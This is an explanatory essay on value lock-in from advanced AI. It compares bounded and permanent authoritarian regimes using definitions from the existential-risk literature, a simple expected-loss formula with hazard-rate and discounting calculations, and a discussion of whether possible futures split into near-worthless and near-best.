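# Bounded and permanent value lock-in from advanced AI

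## What value lock-in is and the ways it can be limited

Value lock-in is an event after which it becomes far more predictable which values powerful people and institutions will hold and act on in the long run. Philosophers and AI researchers who study humanity's long-term future worry about it mainly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A ruler, a state or a small group with AGI might entrench its own values across much of the world. Writers on lock-in often put a permanent outcome like this in the same category as human extinction. But regimes fall, every regime so far has governed only part of the world, and some leave large areas of life alone. It is therefore an open question whether authoritarian control backed by AI would be a total loss of the future or a large loss that could be partial or temporary.

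### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) says that an event locks in some feature of the world if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how that feature will turn out in the long run, and afterward only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. Human extinction is one example it gives. In another, which involves no ruler, many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, and nobody can coordinate them from then on.

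The definition uses the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. This standard is meant to be less subjective than a private hunch without being a fully objective probability. We can then say that a regime is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that we, knowing less than the observer, think there is a 50% chance that the observer would forecast it to be very stable.

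Global value lock-in is this definition applied to values. Before lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset of these, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a different test, under which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change" (quoted in *AGI and Lock-in*). This wording doesn't specify for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose a dictator has AI guards built to dislike any change to the constitution. The guards could perhaps permit a change, but they will never want to, so it is unclear whether change is almost impossible or just very unlikely. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids Ord's wording because it gives no clear answer in cases like this. The paper's own test depends only on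 how predictable the outcome is.

Ord's test does handle one case better. The three authors concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess about society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it probably won't change its mind, though it still could. Both are predictable, but only the thoughtful society can still change, so a test based on the ability to change separates them. This difference matters a lot when judging how bad a lock-in would be.

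The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a looser concept in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He too objects to definitions based on whether escape is possible, because they exclude rulers who could change course but never do, whom he considers among the central cases. His concept requires that an event's effects could easily not have happened, that they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that they change the expected value of the distant future. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI. The outcome could still matter for the value of the future a million years later, even if either country's system of government had changed beyond recognition.

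The last condition excludes lock-in that makes no predictable difference to how good things are, which the 2023 definition includes. Conversely, path-dependence includes effects too slight to be called lock-in. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary here. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, and reads it as describing a large amount of predictable path-dependence, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it are both matters of degree. He also thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of a particular regime or person. A dynasty could die out and leave its ideology in force. The values that persist may even include a procedure for how they are to change over time.

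Finnveden and his co-authors call a lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count global value lock-ins that end sooner, provided these last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is a civilisation from Earth whose values stay fixed for a billion years, until it meets aliens. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for arrangements that hold indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and "dynamism" for when they change over decades, centuries or millennia. A world empire that collapsed after a thousand years would not count as lock-in by either standard, although some forty generations would have lived under it.

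The term "bounded lock-in" extends the usual meaning of lock-in to include control that firmly fixes values for a limited time, over a limited part of the world, or on a limited set of matters. Whether such a regime also determines anything about the long run depends on what it leaves behind.

### Existential catastrophe and dystopia

Existential catastrophe is the usual standard for a total loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adopts a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Neither definition requires anyone to die. A standard example is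 a stable totalitarian world regime that nobody ever escapes.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described one such dystopia as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people.

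He divides dystopias further by who wants them, and an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum gives an example of each. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but people can't coordinate to escape it. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it endures. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system but are wrong to. Bostrom's example is a civilisation that hands everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, so it keeps running with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

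An AI-backed autocracy seems to be an enforced dystopia in Ord's scheme, but it might become a desired one. MacAskill points out that, after AGI, rulers could probably choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of human children as well. The population would then endorse its leader because someone had designed it to, and the regime could do without surveillance and terror. The dystopia would be no better for this change, so its subjects' contentment would be poor evidence of how much had been lost.

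Whether a world counts as a "dystopia" also depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of most value, and what counts as "most" depends on how much value one thinks was attainable. A classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if it permanently gave everyone the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because a world designed for positive experience could contain enormously more value. A near-total loss of value can therefore mean either mass misery or a comfortable world that falls far short of what was possible, and discussions of lock-in often shift between these two meanings.

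*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) offers a more exact scale. It sets the value of humanity's future equal to what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. One candidate definition of existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. On this scale, a regime that left half of the value intact would cause a 50% loss, and a regime that filled the world with torture could cause a loss of more than 100%, because extinction would have been better.

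Greaves imagines an AI-facilitated totalitarian takeover of the world that seems highly likely to be permanent. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe. But if the dictatorship turned out to be short-lived, the observer would have been mistaken under this definition, because most of the future's value was never lost. The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, judged from the evidence at the time. The takeover would then count as one even though humanity later recovered.

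She gives this reason for taking the alternative seriously: if only actual results count, helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe, because it might change which people are later born and so lead, through a chain of events nobody could foresee, to a totalitarian takeover a century later. She finds this implication arguably a little strange, but not fatal to the definition. Neither definition is wrong, since they address different questions, but they lead to different conclusions about a bounded lock-in.

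Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be "drastic", but *Beyond Existential Risk* questions why smaller permanent losses should matter less to our decisions. In its invented example, forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future without the government is worth 100 when extinction is avoided, its expected value is 99, against 95 with the government. The permanent change is therefore the worse option, even though a 5% loss is far smaller than the loss from extinction. Whether a loss is permanent is a separate question from whether it is total, unless one accepts Dichotomy, the view that almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best.

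### Limits in time, reach and content

A lock-in is limited in time if it ends before the civilisation does. It can end without anyone having planned it, for example when a rival defeats the regime, its supporters turn on it, or its rulers give up power. The harm can outlast the regime's control. The regime may have destroyed a culture or given away resources that later generations cannot get back. The lasting reduction in value after a bounded lock-in ends is called its residual loss.

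Lock-in can be limited in reach, meaning who and what it covers. MacAskill notes that even if no power dominates the world, a single country could use AGI to entrench a system within its borders. The EA Forum entry suggests North Korea as an arguable present-day example of a stable dystopia on a local scale, achieved without AGI. Such a limit may not last, since an entrenched country could later come to dominate the world, but the country could also keep a stable share of world power permanently.

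Lock-in can be limited in content, that is, in which values it fixes. *AGI and Lock-in* lists goals that an AGI-run institution might preserve, among them a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, democratic decision-making, and always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. These goals differ greatly in how much they leave open. A weapons ban leaves almost every other question to later generations, while the wishes of one group, if they govern everything, settle every important future decision. Democratic decision-making is unusual because it fixes a procedure for changing things. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

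A regime can be limited on one of these dimensions but not on another. A ban on a single weapon might be worldwide and permanent yet do little harm, while an ideology that governs every part of life might control one country for only a decade. The definitions don't establish how likely any combination is. Finnveden and his co-authors stress that their claims are mostly about what AGI would make feasible, and that people might not want to build such institutions.

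### Two senses of surviving pluralism

The survival of pluralism after a lock-in could mean either of two things. Several independent powers with different values might remain, with none able to overrule the others. Or one regime might control all the force while people go on practising different religions and living by different moral codes. In what follows, "value pluralism" means the first of these, not the philosophical thesis that there are many basic values.

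Global value lock-in can occur even if people living under a single regime hold many different values, because the definition covers only the values of powerful actors. Billions of people could disagree with one another, and the lock-in would still be complete if none of them could influence what the regime did. This variety might matter a great deal to them, but they would have it only as long as the ruler allowed it.

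Lock-in is also possible in a world with several powers. Ten sovereign states whose rulers all shared one ideology would satisfy the definition without any world government. Ten states with ten different ideologies might also satisfy it if each could keep its territory and values permanently, because all other values would be shut out of power. No single value system would decide everything in such a divided world, but whether that would make the future much better is a separate question.

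### Four cases

Four cases illustrate these distinctions. They differ in how long the lock-in lasts and how far it reaches. In each, the ruling group relies on AI to keep control, fixes values across most areas of life, and has values that most people today would consider bad. The figures of 50 and 1,000 years are illustrative and do not come from a forecast.

| Case | Duration | Reach | Other independent powers |
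|---|---|---|---|
| A. National autocracy | 50 years | One country | Yes |
| B. Temporary world regime | 1,000 years | The whole world | None while it lasts |
| C. Permanent partial regime | As long as civilisation lasts | Part of the world | Yes, permanently |
| D. Permanent world regime | As long as civilisation lasts | The whole world | None |

Case A is a familiar kind of tragedy, but it isn't a lock-in under any of the definitions above unless it sets the world on a lasting course. Case C is permanent but not total, so whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the world the regime holds and what the other powers do with the rest. Case D is the unrecoverable dystopia that Ord describes, if the regime's values are bad enough.

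Case B is awkward because the people who saw the regime take power might have had every reason to think they were in case D. Historians looking back from the far future might record a thousand terrible years and then a recovery, perhaps with some residual loss.

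## How duration changes the expected loss

A world regime that lasts a thousand years (case B) and one that never ends (case D) could be equally bad for the people living under them in any given year, but they differ in how many such years there are. A simple model shows how much this difference changes the expected loss, and which assumptions would make the effect almost disappear.

### The loss formula

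Suppose that civilisation has L years ahead of it and that, without the regime, each of those years would be equally valuable. A regime takes power at the start. It covers a share s of the world, removes a fraction d of the value there, and lasts T years. After it ends, every remaining year is worse by a fraction r than it would otherwise have been, which is the residual loss. The regime then costs this fraction of the future's value:

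loss = s·d·(T/L) + r·(1 − T/L)

The first term is the loss during the regime's rule, and the second is the loss afterward. How people fare under the regime determines d, and how much of the world other powers keep determines s. The examples below use illustrative values. Unless stated otherwise, s is 1 and d is 0.9, and L is always a million years, about how long a typical species lasts.

A thousand-year reign with no aftermath loses 0.9 × 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.09%, of the future's value. A permanent regime loses 90%, a thousand times as much. Over such a long period, duration matters more than reach. If the permanent partial regime in case C held a fifth of the world, the loss would be 18%, 200 times the loss in case B, even though the regime in case B ruled everybody. Still, losing 0.09% of the value of a million years is equivalent to losing everything of value in the world for 900 years,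 so the loss is small only in comparison with the whole future.

This formula is a simple case of a more general framework. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The effect of any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. This method requires that value be at least roughly quantitative and that each bit of value can be assigned to a particular time. Classical utilitarianism meets both conditions, but a theory that judges a future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live fails the second. Ord also notes that the framework doesn't cover parts of morality that don't concern value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. So if despotism wrongs its subjects beyond making their lives worse, the formula doesn't count that additional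 wrong.

Ord uses the term "diminution" for a change that multiplies the value of every future moment by the same factor below 1. A permanent regime is a large diminution, and a permanent residual loss is a small one. He calls a change "lasting" only if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he admits that any precise cut-off is arbitrary. In a million-year future, a regime would have to survive for at least 100,000 years to count as lasting.

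### What the regime leaves behind

If the thousand-year regime leaves every later year 1% worse, the total loss rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%, and the loss after the regime ends is eleven times the loss during it. The two losses are equal if later years are only about 0.09% worse. By this measure, what a temporary regime permanently destroys or gives away can easily matter more than how it treats its subjects while in power.

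This result depends on the residual loss being permanent, but Ord allows for effects that fade. If a 1% residual loss halves every thousand years, it adds up to only about 0.0014% of the future, much less than the loss during the reign itself.

Ord challenges supposedly permanent improvements by asking whether the same thing would have happened later anyway. A scientific discovery usually fails this test, because somebody else would have made it eventually. The same reasoning helps identify which damage would be permanent. A regime that bans a branch of science for a thousand years probably only delays it, since later researchers can find the same results. The loss of a species or a work of art is harder to reverse. A temporary regime could also do permanent damage if it was in power when the world permanently settled some question, such as who owns the resources of space.

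Residual loss could even be negative. People who had lived through a world tyranny might build institutions that guard against another one better than ours do, and every later year would then be slightly better than it would have been without the tyranny. The formula still works with a negative residual loss, but it would be rash to count on this benefit.

### When nobody knows how long the regime will last

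People who see a regime take power don't know T. The simplest way to model their uncertainty is with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance per year that a regime still in place comes to an end. The chance that it survives for t years is then e^(−λt). Adding up these chances over the whole future gives its expected duration within L years:

expected duration = (1 − e^(−λL))/λ

The loss formula is linear in T, so we can replace T with the expected duration, provided that s, d and r don't vary with how long the regime lasts. If the regimes most likely to survive were also the mildest, this shortcut would overstate the expected loss.

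| Chance per year that the regime ends | Expected duration within a million years | Expected loss, with no residual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 years | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 632,000 years | 57% |
| Zero | 1,000,000 years | 90% |

A single hazard rate doesn't describe what we know very well, however. We might think that a new regime would probably end eventually, as earlier ones did, but suspect that AI could make it permanent. Say there is a 99% chance that the regime has a hazard rate of 1% a year, and so lasts 100 years on average, and a 1% chance that it never ends. The first possibility contributes 99 years to the expected duration and the second contributes 10,000, so about 99% of the total of roughly 10,100 years comes from the 1% chance of permanence.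 The expected loss is about 0.9%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the regime were certain to have the 1% hazard rate.

Averaging the hazard rates instead of the durations hides this. The average hazard rate here is 0.99% a year, which would give an expected duration of only 101 years. Christian Tarsney explains in a note to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* why such an average misleads. If events occur at a fixed but unknown rate, each year without one is evidence that the rate is low, so the effective rate falls over time. In our example, observers who start with a 1% credence in permanence should raise it to nearly 3% after a century, about 50% after 460 years, and more than 99% after a thousand. People living in the last years of case B would therefore have had very good reason to believe they were in case D.

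The chance of permanence therefore affects the expected duration far more than the average length of a bounded regime does. Raising that average from 100 years to 500 adds about 400 years to the expected duration, while raising the chance of permanence from 1% to 2% adds about 10,000. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanence contributes as much to the expected duration as all the bounded outcomes combined.

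The 1% chance of permanence needs justification, though. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns that probabilities covering a very long period can make extreme claims look modest. He criticizes Bostrom's argument about the value of slightly raising humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires the risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million per century. Similarly, a regime with a constant hazard rate has a 1% chance of lasting a million years only if that rate is below five in a million per year, about 2,000 times lower than the rate for a regime that lasts 100 years on average. To give permanence a 1% chance, one needs a reason to think that some AI-backed regimes would differ in kind from regimes that eventually end.

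Under the expected-value version of Greaves's definition, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys a large fraction of the value we could have expected. The takeover in the example, with a 1% chance of being permanent, destroys about 0.9% of that value. The chance would have to be about 56% for it to destroy half.

### A future that gets better

The analysis so far has treated every year as equally valuable. Ord thinks the future could be vastly more valuable per century than the present, because there could be many more people or their lives could be much better. He suggests that if civilisation spread through space, physical limits might imply that this value would grow with the cube of time.

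Growth makes the loss from a reign at the very beginning an even smaller share of total value. With cubic growth, the first thousand years of a million-year future hold one trillionth of its total value, so the loss from a reign limited to those years is negligible. A permanent regime would still reduce the total by 90%, and a permanent residual loss of 1% would still reduce it by about 1%.

If a regime holds up growth while it is in power, the loss depends on what finally ends the civilisation, according to Ord's analysis of shifting progress earlier or later in time. Suppose the end comes from outside on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out. If the regime freezes progress for a thousand years, the civilisation loses roughly its last thousand years, which would have been the best ones under steady growth. With cubic growth, this is about 0.4% of the total value. If value instead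 rises quickly to a long plateau, it is about 0.1%, close to the original estimate.

If the civilisation instead causes its own end, such as by developing a lethal technology at a certain stage of progress, freezing progress also postpones the end. In Ord's simplest model, a small delay makes the future slightly better, provided that life during the delay is good overall. He cautions that real events speed up or slow down some kinds of progress more than others. For example, a regime that suppressed moral debate while it developed new weapons would change the direction of progress as well as its timing.

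### The risk of extinction

Humanity might also not survive for a million years. If there is a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance that it does is effectively zero. Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of preventing one particular catastrophe often make the mistake of ignoring this kind of background risk, and so overstate the number of future lives at stake.

*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model to show how extinction risk limits the expected value of the future. If every century has the same value and the same extinction risk x, the expected value of the future is (1 − x)/x times the value of one century. That multiple is 999 when the risk is 0.1% per century, 99 when it is 1%, and 4 when it is 20%. Some well-known estimates put the risk for the present century at around 20%.

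With a 1% risk, the next thousand years make up 9.6% of the expected future instead of 0.1%. A regime that rules for that whole period removes 8.6% of the value we could expect, while a permanent regime still removes 90%. The permanent regime is now about ten times as bad as the thousand-year one, instead of a thousand times. With a 20% risk, the next thousand years hold 89% of the expected future, so it hardly matters whether the regime ends after that. In the mixed example above, the 1% chance of permanence now accounts for only about half of the expected loss.

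Thorstad doesn't draw these conclusions about lock-in. His models treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction, and he deliberately leaves aside those that ruin the future without ending it. But the same arithmetic also applies to lock-in, and it creates a problem for anyone who thinks both that extinction risk will stay high indefinitely and that a permanent regime would be far worse than a long one. Persistently high extinction risk reduces the number of future people a permanent regime can be expected to oppress.

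There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to reintroduce growth. If the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, then the next thousand years hold only about 0.5% of the expected future even with a 1% risk per century. The other is to accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level if we survive. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.01% after that, the next thousand years hold only about 0.2% of the expected value of a million-year future, and the permanent regime is again hundreds of times worse. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Accepting or rejecting it affects the comparison between cases B and D more than almost any fact about the regimes themselves.

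### Discounting the future

Economists often give later benefits and costs less weight than earlier ones. If harm counts for 1% less with each year of delay, a regime that lasts 100 years is 63% as bad as a permanent one, and a regime that lasts 500 years is 99% as bad. Cases B and D become practically the same. In the mixed example, the 1% chance of permanence would contribute only about 2% of the expected loss, and the rest would come from the regime that eventually ends.

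Much therefore depends on whether discounting is justified here. Ord considers four reasons for it and accepts none of them for this purpose:

- Future people may be richer and get less out of each extra dollar, and money can earn interest in the meantime. These are good reasons to discount money, but the loss formula counts value directly.
- People may simply prefer good things sooner. Ord cites experimental evidence that they are roughly indifferent about timing when the benefits go to others, and he follows most moral philosophers in rejecting this preference.
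- We may not survive to receive later benefits. This is a real consideration, but it is better to model the risk openly, as in the extinction examples, than to hide it in a discount rate that never changes.
- Without discounting, the value of an endless future might be infinite, which makes comparisons hard. Ord avoids the difficulty by considering only futures of finite length.

The moral disagreement is about the second reason. At a discount rate of 1% a year, torturing one person today is as bad as torturing about 148 people five centuries from now, which would be hard to justify to those people. But rejecting discounting gives enormous influence to guesses about the very distant future, which Ord acknowledges are often unreliable when nobody has made them the focus of study. Discounting keeps those guesses from determining the whole result, but only by assuming that the far future hardly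 matters, which is the point in dispute.

### Views centred on people now alive

Some people reject the comparison for a different reason, which is that they hold one kind of "person-affecting" view, on which what matters is how things go for people who already exist. With ordinary lifespans, nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a little over a century, so cases B and D would be the same for them, with the regime lasting the rest of their lives in both. Case A might be much better for them, because many would live outside the regime's borders and some of its subjects would outlive it.

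They might still care about their grandchildren or hope that their work will outlast them, which would give them some reason to prefer B. Medical advances that let them live for thousands of years would give them a much stronger reason. In an asymmetric version of the view, a future life full of suffering counts against an outcome, but the absence of a happy life doesn't. Under this version, the difference between B and D is huge if the regime makes people's lives worse than not existing, but very small if it merely keeps the world comfortable and mediocre.

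Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that person-affecting views face extreme difficulties and can't defeat the case for caring about the distant future. His own thesis is that the general course our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in terms of good and bad consequences for the world. He includes what he calls trajectory changes as well as extinction, and concludes that the focus should be on the trajectory rather than on existential risk alone. A permanent 1% residual loss would be among his concerns, even though few people would call it an existential catastrophe.

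One of Beckstead's arguments begins with conserving resources. He thinks it is natural to say that the importance of this work grows in proportion to the number of future people it will affect. If that is right, and the population stays the same size, permanent lock-in is a thousand times worse than a thousand-year lock-in for the same reason that a poison leak affecting a thousand villages is worse than one affecting a single village.

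Beckstead's case rests on several assumptions that the loss formula shares. The most important one here is Period Independence, roughly the idea that each period adds to the value of history according to how well it goes, whatever happens in other periods. Some philosophers think instead that there is a limit to how much value extra flourishing can add. Suppose the limit is the value of 50,000 good years. A world that recovers after a thousand years of tyranny will easily reach it, so the tyranny causes no loss in the end. But a permanent regime that leaves 10% of value intact for a million years also reaches it, since it produces the equivalent of 100,000 good years. Permanent tyranny would then cause no loss either, which is hard to believe. Beckstead argues against such limits, but he acknowledges in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that if we significantly relax assumptions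 like these, the far future matters much less and other priorities, such as health in the developing world, become more pressing.

### What preventing a lock-in would achieve

How bad a regime would be is different from how valuable it is to prevent it, and Tarsney's paper is mostly about the value of prevention. It examines longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future, and whether those effects last long enough to matter.

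Tarsney considers attempts to put the world in a better state in the hope that it will stay there instead of in a worse one. These attempts can fail because the good state doesn't last, or because the world would have recovered from the bad state without our help. He calls either kind of event a nullifying event, because once it happens, the state of the world no longer depends on what we did. If humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value each year, the benefit of an intervention is proportional to the expected time until the first nullifying event. The mathematics is the same as in the formula for expected duration above.

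In the case of lock-in, nullifying events include the fall of the regime we were trying to prevent, the rise of an equally bad regime in a world that had escaped the first, and extinction. The second is easy to overlook. Suppose we prevent a permanent world regime, but each year there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance that another permanent regime of the same kind takes over. Our success then lasts 10,000 years on average. If the first regime would have destroyed 90% of the value of a million-year future, we have saved only about 0.9% of that value. Saving the rest would require making the world permanently resistant to takeovers.

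Tarsney's results are extremely sensitive to how often nullifying events occur. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, using assumptions deliberately unfavourable to the long-term option. If humanity remains on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good only if nullifying events occur less often than about once in 80 million years. If humanity settles other stars, the threshold is once in 7,400 years. With more generous assumptions about what the money achieves and how much value Earth will support, the threshold for remaining on Earth becomes about once in 170 years. He tentatively concludes that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, rather than billions or trillions.

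He also suspects that changes to values and institutions are less persistent than the difference between survival and extinction, because later generations can reverse them or achieve them by another route. This is plausible for ordinary reforms. A successful lock-in would be an exception by definition, since it stops later generations from changing course. But the suspicion still applies to a world that avoids lock-in, because avoiding one takeover doesn't make a free world secure against the next.

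A further worry is that a small probability decides so much. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism may rest on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, and many people doubt that expected value is a good guide in such situations. Beckstead calls the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. He argues that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious, and says he has no solution. To test how far a conclusion depends on unlikely extremes, we can ignore the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability. In the mixed example, ignoring the worst 1% of outcomes removes permanence altogether, and the expected duration falls to about 100 years. Few people would ignore a 1% chance of disaster in ordinary life, so an argument based on that figure isn't fanatical. In a future of a trillion years, a one-in-ten-billion chance of permanence would also add 100 years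 to the expected duration, as much as an ordinary mortal regime, but many people would reasonably refuse to give the two equal weight.

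## How bad the future would be under a lasting regime

The comparisons of duration assumed that a regime destroys 90% of the value of every year it rules, but a permanent regime might make the world only slightly worse than it would otherwise have been, or so much worse that an empty universe would be better. How bad it would be depends partly on how value varies across possible futures and partly on what the people in charge want.

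### Whether there are futures in between

Dichotomy holds that almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best. If so, a lasting regime must eliminate either almost none of the future's value or almost all of it, rather than 20% or 50%. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi add that, under Dichotomy, nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters.

They examine the claim because it would support a principle of Bostrom's called Maxipok, which tells people who act for the impartial good to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They split the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b in which we waste our time or money, into two parts:

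effect of x = (P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The first term is the gain from reducing the risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from improving futures without one. If Dichotomy holds, the second term is always tiny.

Suppose, for illustration, that we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that a free future is worth 1. Suppose also that one in ten futures without a catastrophe contains a mild permanent regime that reduces the future's value by 20%, so K is 0.98. Ruling out that regime would raise K to 1 and expected value by 0.016. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 18.4% would achieve the same gain. Under Dichotomy, the mild regime couldn't exist.

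Dichotomy looks implausible for dictatorships in particular, because a dictator with secure control of the world could aim for the best outcome, the worst, or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi make this point but think three defences of Dichotomy deserve a proper answer.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would then go on to achieve perhaps 90%. If this applied to dictators too, a lasting despotism would lose little of that value in the long run, because the despot would eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) held this view.

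An argument from economics suggests that a ruler who cared only weakly about moral aims would still spend nearly everything on them. Suppose a person's preferences have the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar spent on oneself adds less and less to U, while each extra dollar spent on moral aims adds about the same amount. Someone rich enough will then spend nearly all their money on moral aims, and a ruler who controlled a post-AGI economy would be rich enough.

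A ruler's self-interested wishes can keep growing in proportion to resources. For example, the ruler might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Moral aims can also be mistaken, as when a devout ruler builds endless temples. Giving by today's very rich is weak evidence that wealth doesn't by itself make people altruistic. Forethought estimates that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, around 6% of what their total wealth would earn at a 5% return.

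Superintelligent advisers might help a ruler reason better about ethics, but only if the ruler wanted that. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. A ruler who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could avoid hearing them, or commit his resources in advance so that he could not redirect them later.

Forethought also presents a dilemma about morality. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem alien to most people, who might not want to act on them even after learning them. If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with the same values. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to fill the universe with.

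The argument from moral convergence is especially weak for one-person rule. In an open society, a minority that has reached better moral views can try to persuade others or bargain with them. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's own views have to converge, and the dictator has every means of preventing that. It might still happen, so we can't put the expected value of a permanent dictatorship at exactly zero.

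### A ceiling on value

The next defence is that value has an upper limit, and a fairly low one. Under such a limit, as in the earlier example of 50,000 good years, even a permanent regime might cost nothing in the end. MacAskill and Assadi consider theories of this form:

value of a future = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Each v is one individual's wellbeing, and f always rises with total wellbeing but levels off below a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, the value of nearly any decent civilisation that survives will come close to it.

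Intuitively, a future can be good enough that it isn't worth taking a high risk of extinction for a better one. Suppose a society had a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with unspoiled nature and very little animal suffering. Few of us would give up that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi share this intuition.

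There are several objections to the argument that most futures would be close to the best possible because value has a ceiling. The ceiling would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. A ceiling also makes the value of what we do today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems absurd. If there are many alien civilisations, anything humans do is a small change to an enormous total. The curve relating that total to value is almost straight over so small a change, so in practice the theory would compare our options in much the same way as a theory without a ceiling.

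These replies weaken the defence, though they don't remove the intuition behind it. A bigger problem for the defence is that a ceiling on how good the future can be doesn't limit how bad it can be. The value of a future under a regime that produces a great deal of misery could fall anywhere in a wide range below zero, so such futures wouldn't form the two distinct clusters that Dichotomy requires.

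### The best uses of resources

On the third defence, there may be no ceiling, but the best use of resources is vastly better than almost every other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the physical process that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that produced anything else would achieve almost nothing by comparison. More precisely, they claim that beneficial uses that fall clearly short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the near-best ones.

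The evidence on how much better the best experiences are than other good ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next one. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. People's choices also don't suggest a thousandfold gap between the best moments of their lives and the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare a guarantee of ten years as good as those moments with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. They think the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly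 worse.

They are agnostic about the claim but reject one argument for it. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this doesn't mean that almost all likely ones are. Hardly any possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors still makes cars. Even if the claim is true, different groups might control different shares of the universe, which would allow intermediate outcomes.

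This defence is also of little use for judging a despot, because it makes nearly every kind of government look like a disaster. If only valorium matters, a democracy that filled the galaxy with comfortable human lives would lose more than 99.9% of possible value, just as a humane dictatorship would.

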